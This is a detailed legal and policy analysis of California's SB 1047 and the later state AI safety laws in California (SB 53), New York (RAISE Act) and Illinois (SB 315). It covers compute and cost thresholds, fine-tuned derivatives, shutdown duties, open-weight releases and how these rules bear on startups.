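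Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model with 2.9 × 10^25 operations, which costs $29 million at the same price per operation. B's version is a derivative of A's model. B is not a developer under the bill, so it needs no safety protocol, audit or shutdown capability. Before publishing, A must take reasonable care that versions like B's will not cause a critical harm, but it doesn't have to be able to shut down B's copy.

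Now suppose B uses 3.1 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $31 million. B's version is a new covered model, and B has all the duties of a developer, including having a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before the fine-tuning starts. B can easily meet the shutdown duty if it keeps the model on its own servers, but if it publishes the new weights, it is in the same position as A. A still has some responsibility, because its own protocol had to address the possibility that people would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

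The $10 million test makes no difference at these prices, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. It would start to matter once computing became three times cheaper, which would take a little under three years at the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured.

Few companies would have reached the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so the original developer would nearly always have remained responsible. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a company fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to train it on 50 trillion more tokens, over three times as many as Moonshot used for the initial training of Kimi K2. Even Cursor's training on top of Kimi K2.5, at three times the base model's estimated compute, comes to roughly 1.7 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

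The bill placed its safety duties on developers, and a company that fine-tuned a model below the bill's threshold did not count as one. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to argue in its letter that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, including startups that build on open models. The firm was right that the text at the time set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August version added one.

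The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a better objection to its own rule. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, the original training used 65 million times as many tokens. The threshold therefore made the original developer responsible for a vast range of changes, and the committee admitted it was "not clear that this is possible". Its remedy was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

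The August amendment also introduced what looks like a drafting error. It added the $10 million threshold to the definition of a derivative as well as to that of a new covered model. Under a literal reading, a version fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the definition of a derivative excluded the modifications that worry safety researchers most.

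An open-source developer would probably have failed if it had argued from this that it had no duty to consider cheaply fine-tuned versions. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, which suggests that the bill's supporters never intended a minimum cost. The developer's tests also had to assess "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards at any price. If a cheaply altered model caused a disaster, a court could still find that the original had "materially enabled" it.

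### The duties that still applied after publication

The control limit applied to some of the developer's duties and not to others. The California Legislature's final text divides them as follows.

| Duty of the developer | Does it cover copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Protect against misuse and unsafe modification through reasonable cybersecurity | Not for derivatives; the wording is unclear for "the covered model" |
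| Report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them | Not for derivatives; the same uncertainty |
| Take reasonable care that the model and its derivatives don't cause or materially enable critical harm | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that people can trace harmful actions to the model or derivative | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, including risk from derivatives |

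The shutdown amendments didn't answer an objection to the duty to protect against unsafe modification. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that large open-source models would be hard to develop or use in California because developers had to prevent other people from modifying them. This fairly described the February bill, which required reasonable safeguards to stop individuals from making a derivative that caused critical harm. The final bill was milder, requiring reasonable cybersecurity measures and covering only derivatives the developer controlled. But it didn't limit "the covered model" to what the developer controlled, a gap legislators had just closed in the shutdown definition. A developer would again have had to argue that a downloaded copy is a derivative.

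The duty to guard against harm was not limited to models under the developer's control. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. Few of the safeguards that protect a hosted model would have kept working once the weights were public.

The attribution duty was easier to meet than it first appears. The February version of the bill required developers to make harm traceable to the model "and any user responsible", which would have taken records that nobody collects for a downloaded model. The committee removed the reference to the user. A developer could then have tried to comply by using watermarks or tests of whether one model was derived from another. Neither method works reliably against someone who wants to hide a model's origin, but the bill required only reasonable care.

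Publishing a model's weights could also have extended the developer's annual filing duty indefinitely. A developer would have had to file a signed statement of compliance every year while its covered model remained in public use or available for it. The developer of a hosted model could have ended this duty by withdrawing the model. A developer that published weights might have had to keep filing for as long as anyone used a copy, if copies counted as the covered model. If they instead counted as derivatives outside the developer's control, the filings could have ended once the developer stopped offering the model.

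### Court orders and computing clusters

Early versions of SB 1047 explicitly gave courts strong remedies. Under the February text, a court could order a full shutdown or the deletion of a covered model and its weights. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that businesses relying on a model might suddenly lose it. Customers of hosted models faced the greatest risk, since a company with its own copy of the weights could have kept running the model.

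The final August text did not list deletion or shutdown among the remedies. It allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court thought appropriate, which was probably broad enough for a judge to order a developer to stop serving a model or delete its own copy. The change may even have made such orders easier to get, because the February text let a court order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The August text attached a similar condition to its main financial penalty but not to injunctions. Under either version, an order against the developer would have left downloaded copies running.

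The bill's other shutdown duty could have stopped some of those copies. It applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines with very fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask what it was for, keep access records, and be able to shut down the machines promptly.

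The February version of the bill called for this capability "in the event of an emergency". The California Legislature's final text dropped that phrase and specified resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control", regardless of who had developed the model. If company B ran company A's published weights on a large rented cluster, the cluster's owner had to be able to stop B, but A did not.

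This was a sensible place for the duty, because the owner of a machine can always turn it off, but it would have covered little. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a customer who rented a few servers would have stayed below the threshold, as would anyone using their own computers. The bill also gave operators no rule for when to act, so they would have had to decide for themselves, or wait for a court, before cutting off a paying customer.

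### Could a developer have published a covered model?

After the August amendments, the shutdown duty no longer prevented an open release. The remaining duties might still have prevented one, depending mainly on what "reasonable care" would have meant for a developer that publishes its weights.

On a permissive reading, the developer had to do what a careful company in its position would do. It could run a worst-case test, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and publish if the model added little to what people could already do. Several changes in the bill support this reading. The June text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and the final text changed this to "will". The final definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, as well as harm that the developer's creation,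 storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

On a restrictive reading, the developer needed safeguards that worked, and no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. The bill required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". It didn't specify whether to compare a company that published its weights with others that did the same or with companies that hosted their models and could monitor every user. After a catastrophe, the second comparison would have made an open release look very bad. A cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing the weights, even if the company might have won in court.

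The permissive reading fits the text better, and it would have allowed developers to publish models that passed a demanding worst-case test. The restrictive reading is right about models that are safe only because they refuse dangerous requests or because someone monitors their users. A developer could lawfully have hosted such a model but could hardly have published it, because SB 1047 expressly banned releases that pose an unreasonable risk.

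Developers would still have had to judge what counted as "unreasonable". The bill required them to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. But a developer that had published its weights could have done little about a danger it discovered in the second year, so it would have needed a much wider margin of safety at the start.

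## California's SB 1047 and startups: thresholds, costs and the veto

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, yet startups that had never spent close to that were among its most vocal opponents. More than 130 founders signed a letter against it with Y Combinator, a startup incubator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* notes that the signatories included healthcare and finance companies.

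These companies had reasons to care about a bill that would not yet have applied to them. They might later train larger models, the state might lower the threshold, and Meta might stop publishing the models they built on. Legislators also kept amending the bill, so some of the founders' objections were accurate at first but out of date by the time it passed.

### What 10^26 operations cost

A new model had to exceed both of the bill's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million at average cloud prices. To see how the two tests interact, take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of the Nvidia H100 chips common in 2024. Assume that training achieves 40% of the peak speed and that a chip rents for $2 an hour. The number of chip-hours is then

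10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million,

or about 32,000 chips running for three months. The rent comes to $139 million. These are round assumptions and the answer is sensitive to them: at $3 an hour the same run costs $208 million, and at $1.44 it costs $100 million.

The next table starts from the $2 price and applies Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year.

| Years later | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Test that is harder to meet |
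|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Compute |
| 1 | $93 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | Cost |
| 2 | $63 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | Cost |
| 3 | $42 million | 2.4 × 10^26 | Cost |

A run of exactly this size would drop out of the bill's scope in about ten months. A startup that spent $40 million on each new model would never come under the bill, even in the fourth year, when that amount would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold with inflation from 2026.

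Growing budgets have the opposite effect. Andreessen Horowitz, which led much of the opposition, cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If the $40 million startup kept pace, it would spend about $110 million the following year on 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the law would cover it. So the founders' worry was justified if their company was trying to catch up with OpenAI or Google, but not if it expected to benefit from cheaper computing.

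### Would the threshold have reached startups?

Opponents often argued that falling training costs would bring more companies under the bill. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that better algorithms would let models trained with far fewer operations match a 10^26 model of 2024, and concluded that the threshold would then cover many more companies. Under a fixed threshold this conclusion is backwards, because a developer that needs fewer operations stays below it.

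His argument did fit the first version of the bill, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little computing it used. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) explains this clause and welcomes it because it would have caught efficient but dangerous models. By June legislators had dropped the clause and added the $100 million test, a large concession to startups.

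Andreessen Horowitz was not reassured, claiming that early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. It pointed out that several of its own companies had raised more than that from investors. But funding also has to pay for salaries, experiments and serving customers, so raising $100 million does not mean spending that much on one model. The firm also compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" no faster than today's phones. This is a good argument against a threshold based on computing speed alone, but not against one that includes a price test, which a phone would never have met.

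The firm's third piece of evidence rested on a misreading of the bill. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would triple within a year. But the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to companies that fine-tuned a model already above the main threshold, and no such model was known at the time.

Midha also complained that nobody knew what counted as a training cost, and asked about salaries, data and earlier runs. The June text already settled most of this, because it counted only computing, at average market prices. That excluded engineers' pay and meant a company couldn't lower its counted cost by negotiating a discount. The text was less clear about whether failed runs counted, which would have mattered to a company with training costs just below $100 million.

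Daniel Jeffries, who ran a startup called Kentaurus AI, feared that a regulator could move the threshold, according to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the number of operations but not the $100 million, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) emphasised. At the prices above, cutting the compute threshold to 10^25 would at first have added only runs costing between $100 million and $139 million. After a year it would have added none.

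Until August the objection was stronger for fine-tuning, because the agency could have lowered that threshold far enough to reach startups that adapted a covered model. Legislators then added a $10 million minimum. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told worried readers that only a new law could then bring smaller companies in. Founders could reply that California might well pass such a law, but that is a reason to oppose the later law, and the same reply would apply to any threshold.

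### Penalties and the threat of perjury

For a first violation, the final bill let the state's Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. For the $139 million run, the limits would be about $14 million and $42 million. The June version applied the percentages to all development costs except labour, which would usually be a larger sum. The August amendments also restricted these penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety.

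Weil thought the penalties should not be based on the cost of training a model, which may have little to do with the damage it can cause. A first penalty of $14 million is under 3% of the $500 million in damage the bill used to define a catastrophic cyberattack. Courts could also have awarded damages, but only if the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. Weil wanted developers to pay for the harm their models caused even if they had been careful. Startups would have liked such a rule much less than SB 1047, because a small company can control how careful it is more easily than it can insure against a catastrophe.

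The Y Combinator letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The warning was based on a clause that required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a case against the bill by the tech industry group Chamber of Progress.

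Senator Wiener called the claim that founders could be jailed for failing to foresee a misuse "categorically false". He was right about the law, because perjury requires a wilfully false statement, and an honest mistake is not one. Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded this in its letter to him.

In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, made a more careful version of the complaint. He said perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but nobody can know how a jury will judge a prediction about a general-purpose technology ten years later. Even an innocent founder might have feared being investigated. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and left only the existing law on giving false documents to a public agency.

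That change did not affect another of Andreessen Horowitz's predictions, that lawyers would advise startups to list every conceivable risk in their certificates, making the certificates less informative. Developers still had to file an annual statement assessing the critical harms their models might cause, so they would still have had an incentive to pad it.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

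The June text required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its only clarification of that phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The complaint that this was too vague seems fair, particularly for a company that couldn't afford to litigate the meaning.

In August legislators replaced it with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The final text from the California Legislature listed factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive. These included the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that took reasonable care would have met the standard even if something went wrong. The California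 Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) still accused the bill of demanding "unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability", though neither charge was true by September.

The comparison with similar developers could have hurt startups because it depended on how powerful their models were, regardless of company size. A startup that trained a model as capable as Google's would have had to defend a protocol written by a few people against one written by a large safety department.

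The amendments also addressed several smaller complaints. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that critics expected to set standards on its own, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. A nine-member board, including one member from the open-source community, would have had to approve the agency's rules. The final text exempted unredacted protocols and audit reports from public records requests, after Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors could use such requests to obtain trade secrets. Legislators also dropped a requirement, criticised by startups, that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.

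Injunctions remained a problem because the final bill let the Attorney General seek one before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) raised this in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, and also worried that ambiguous audit rules could draw attention away from the most serious risks. Goldman reported that in July Wiener had insisted the Attorney General could sue only after a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed, but even then an imminent threat would have been enough.

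### Would startups have lost their free models?

Many startups worried more about Meta's duties under the bill than their own, because they built products on its Llama models and feared that Meta would keep future models closed. The AI Alliance repeated this warning when it asked for a veto, arguing that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. Exempting small companies could not have resolved this concern, because it was about how Meta would react.

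The bill would not have affected the models startups were already using. Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which would cost about $53 million at the prices above. A successor trained with three times as much compute would have exceeded both thresholds. Even with the shutdown duty limited to its own copies, Meta would have had to take reasonable care over other people's modified versions. It is hard to say whether Meta would have stopped publishing models that large. It could have kept releasing smaller models that the bill did not cover, and those would have been enough for most startups.

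Weil accepted that the bill might inhibit open releases and thought this was justified. He argued that a developer should have to restrict access to its model if it can't be confident that the model is harmless in the wrong hands. This is persuasive for a model that could help someone kill many people, but it doesn't help a startup that loses a model it needs for processing invoices because Meta's lawyers are worried about releasing it.

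Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that he supported the aim of making developers more accountable, but noted that public bodies, philanthropies and groups of researchers also train large models together. Such a project might pass the $100 million threshold without a legal department or any revenue.

### Would compliance have favoured incumbents?

Large companies can spread a fixed cost over more business. If writing a protocol, testing a model and paying an auditor cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, that would be 3% of the price of a $100 million model and 0.3% of the price of a $1 billion one. Midha called the bill a regressive tax on innovation for this reason, and Andreessen Horowitz added that big companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel.

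The argument is right about companies just above the threshold. Companies below it would have faced no such cost, so most startups would have gained a small advantage over their largest competitors. Midha went further and called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that big companies had shaped it to keep rivals out. Transformer's finding that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill, and that many opposed it, is evidence against this.

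Chamber of Progress argued instead that large companies would benefit because the early drafts treated derivative models more leniently than new ones. That leniency would also have helped startups, which are the companies that most often build on someone else's model.

The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give startups and academics access to hardware they couldn't afford. The final version only called for a consortium to design the cluster, and only if the state provided money. A letter published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, whose signatories included the startup group Engine, complained that CalCompute might never exist.

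### Who opposed the bill and who supported it

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in open-source developers and other AI startups. Venture capital firms make most of their money from the few investments that grow very large, so the firm had a direct interest in a law that only its most successful companies would face. Y Combinator's business is similar. The two firms' campaign included letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, according to Wiener's reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

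Meta and Google, both likely to train covered models, wrote to legislators against the bill. Meta also published its models' weights. OpenAI, which was also likely to train covered models, said that the federal government should regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. OpenAI's letter made few arguments of its own and relied on the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, according to *Lies and deception*, an article that attacks Andreessen Horowitz's campaign.

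Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law that the proposal was "troubling" and might concentrate the technology in a few big companies. An institute she co-directed received money from Google, IBM and others, but academics also had their own reason to worry, because much of their research depends on open models. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of models, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography, rather than the models themselves. Wiener replied that other California bills already dealt with such uses.

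The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, supported it, as did a number of small AI companies and the state's largest service workers' union. Goldman reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety is linked to the first sponsor, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. His centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation tied to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned that AI could destroy humanity. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, used this connection to dismiss the bill's supporters instead of answering them.

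Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and got about half of what it wanted. On August 21 it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic would have had to comply, but it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so the law would have put more pressure on competitors with weaker policies. It judged the burden feasible "for companies like ours" and expected smaller companies to be largely exempt. Its judgement of feasibility is useful evidence about large AI companies, but weak evidence about a startup that had only just crossed the threshold.

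### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. His veto message doesn't mention startups, open-source models, perjury or the shutdown duty.

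Newsom's complaint that the law would miss smaller developers runs against the startups' complaint that it might reach them. Both concerned the $100 million test, which no agency could lower. This protected startups from a regulator that wanted to expand the law, but it also left the state with no quick way to respond if a cheap model proved dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted in June that legislators might have to lower the figure themselves.

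Newsom had a point about small models, as Kimi K2.5's results later confirmed. This is a reason to add a test of what models can do. But it doesn't justify leaving the largest models without safety rules in the meantime, because a law that misses some dangerous models can still reduce the risk from the ones it covers.

He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Ng and Midha had likewise wanted the law to focus on uses. This approach has a weakness for the harms in SB 1047. A general-purpose model that summarises emails for one customer may help another to attack a power grid, and the developer can't assess that danger by looking only at the first customer.

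A law based on use could also have been worse for many startups. Most of the startups that asked for rules on applications sell applications themselves. For example, a ten-person company that uses AI to help doctors choose treatments makes critical decisions with sensitive data, so a law based on use could cover it, but it would have had no duties under SB 1047.

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, disputed the veto message line by line. He pointed out that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Newsom said that developers must adopt safety protocols, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only law might be justified. He wanted such a law to rest on more evidence about how AI systems were developing, and on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles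 Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

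## The state laws that passed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower bill by the same senator. It took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois then passed laws modelled on it. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. None requires a developer to be able to shut down a model or forbids the release of a dangerous one.

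The new approach came from the experts Newsom turned to after the veto. Their leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had called SB 1047 "troubling". Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53 set no standards for the plans and only made developers explain what they do. A developer that publishes weights therefore no longer has to guess what a court would consider "reasonable care". But a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

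### What a developer with less than $500 million in revenue must do

SB 53 dropped the $100 million training-cost test and sorts developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small lab controlled by a big company counts as large. Early versions of the bill had no revenue test. In July 2025 the committee added one with a threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in a proposal, and by September the threshold had risen to $500 million.

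Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, from testing for dangerous capabilities to securing unreleased weights. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has a shorter list of duties:

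- Publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model card with this information is enough.
- Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
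- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- Explain any redactions in the documents it publishes, and keep the full versions for five years.
- Tell employees who work on these risks about their right to report dangers and violations, and don't silence or punish them for doing so.

Most developers already publish the facts that the transparency report requires when they launch a model, so the report costs far less than the audits and safety protocols in SB 1047. SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that never published its report would face no fine under the act. Its main legal exposure is to retaliation suits by its own employees, who can recover legal fees from a frontier developer of any size if they win.

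Very few companies may be in this lower tier. The three models that public estimates place above 10^26 operations came from OpenAI and xAI, neither of them small. The tier matters more to a startup that expects to enter it and later outgrow it. A frontier developer that passes $500 million in revenue during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, and California gives it no grace period to write a framework.

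SB 53 also addresses the founders' fear that a regulator would lower the thresholds. The July version let the Attorney General redefine who was covered. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. Startups are not guaranteed a permanent exemption, though. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks later and that "additional legislation may be needed".

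### The shutdown disclosure that legislators dropped

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a mild shutdown provision to SB 53. It would have required a developer to disclose in its safety plan whether it could promptly shut down copies of its models that it "owned and controlled". A developer could have complied by saying that it could not. The requirement would not have applied to open-weight models, which the committee recognised were outside the developer's control.

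The enacted law dropped the provision. It requires the framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" but never mentions shutdown. Legislators probably removed the disclosure on September 5, when amendments gave the bill its final structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown mandate among the controversial parts of SB 1047 that the new law left out. New York and Illinois used California's wording, so their laws have no shutdown disclosure either.

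A shutdown duty can still arise from a developer's own promises. If a large frontier developer writes in its framework that it will withdraw a model under certain conditions, it must do so or face a penalty. It may change the framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that releases weights should therefore limit any such promise to the copies it runs itself.

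### Does fine-tuning an open model make a startup a frontier developer?

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a startup fine-tunes it with 10^22, or 20,000 times fewer. Two definitions in SB 53 determine whether the startup becomes a frontier developer.

Under the first, the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The second defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power to train it.

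On a broad reading, the operations used to train the original model count toward the startup's version. The total is then 2.0001 × 10^26, so the version is a frontier model. The startup is also a frontier developer, because the definition of that term refers to the same count. On a narrow reading, the startup is not a frontier developer even if its version is a frontier model, because the startup itself used only 10^22 operations.

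The narrow reading is better supported. The July 2025 text covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and counted later modifications without specifying whose. Legislators then added the words "the developer applies" and a requirement about the computing power the person "has used". That requirement would have no effect if another company's computing counted toward a startup's total. The broad reading also conflicts with the act's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the narrow reading, the counting rule still stops a developer from splitting one model's training into stages that each stay below the threshold.

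No California agency appears to have issued guidance on this. The Department of Technology's review would be a natural place to address it, since the review must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it. New York copied both of California's definitions, and a new state office there can clarify them by regulation. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits California's words about what the person has used. The quoted phrase still most naturally describes the startup's own training, but the broad reading is easier to defend in Illinois than in California.

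On the narrow reading, nobody has a frontier developer's duties for a model if two companies split the training and neither uses 10^26 operations itself, even if the total is above that threshold. For example, one company might publish a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and another might train it further with 6 × 10^25. The training of Cursor's Composer models is split in a similar way, but the models are too small to count on either reading.

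A startup that lost this argument would only have to publish the short report, report incidents and respect its employees' rights. SB 1047 would have imposed far heavier duties on a company that became a developer by fine-tuning, but it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, as the EU does and the three state laws do not.

### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California settled on the final text of SB 53. This version was closer to SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It banned them from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have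 raised the same doubts about open releases as SB 1047. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A model could count as a frontier model if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It could also qualify through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one and so gets much of its ability with much less computing. The cost threshold for distilled models was only $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A startup that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would still have been far below the $100 million total. The clause mainly stopped a large developer from avoiding its duties by releasing a small imitation of its own frontier model.

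Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a mixture of the two, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* gives the signing dates as December 19, 2025 for the original bill and March 27, 2026 for the amendment.

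The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with a new one. It removes the training-cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on risky deployment. It also adopts California's thresholds and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), still attributes the repealed $100 million training-cost test to New York.

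New York is stricter than California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Every two years, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement that names their major owners. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements. However, New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. This helps some groups that publish models, but none of the three states exempts open-source developers as such.

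Published accounts disagree about when the RAISE Act takes effect because the date changed. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) shows that date. Section 3 of the amendment changed the date to January 1, 2027, and took effect immediately. The state's official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), also gives January 1, 2027, so developers should use that date. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after March 19, so the original text seems to have been in force for about a week.

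### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the US AI market. Few developers would give up that much of the market to avoid the laws.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor must get access to unredacted documents and check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

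Audits were among the costs of SB 1047 that most worried startups. Illinois requires them only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that has just become large gets 90 days before the requirement applies. The hypothetical $3 million compliance cost used earlier for SB 1047 would be at most 0.6% of such a company's revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
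| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties (large developers only) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

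### What the laws require when a developer publishes weights

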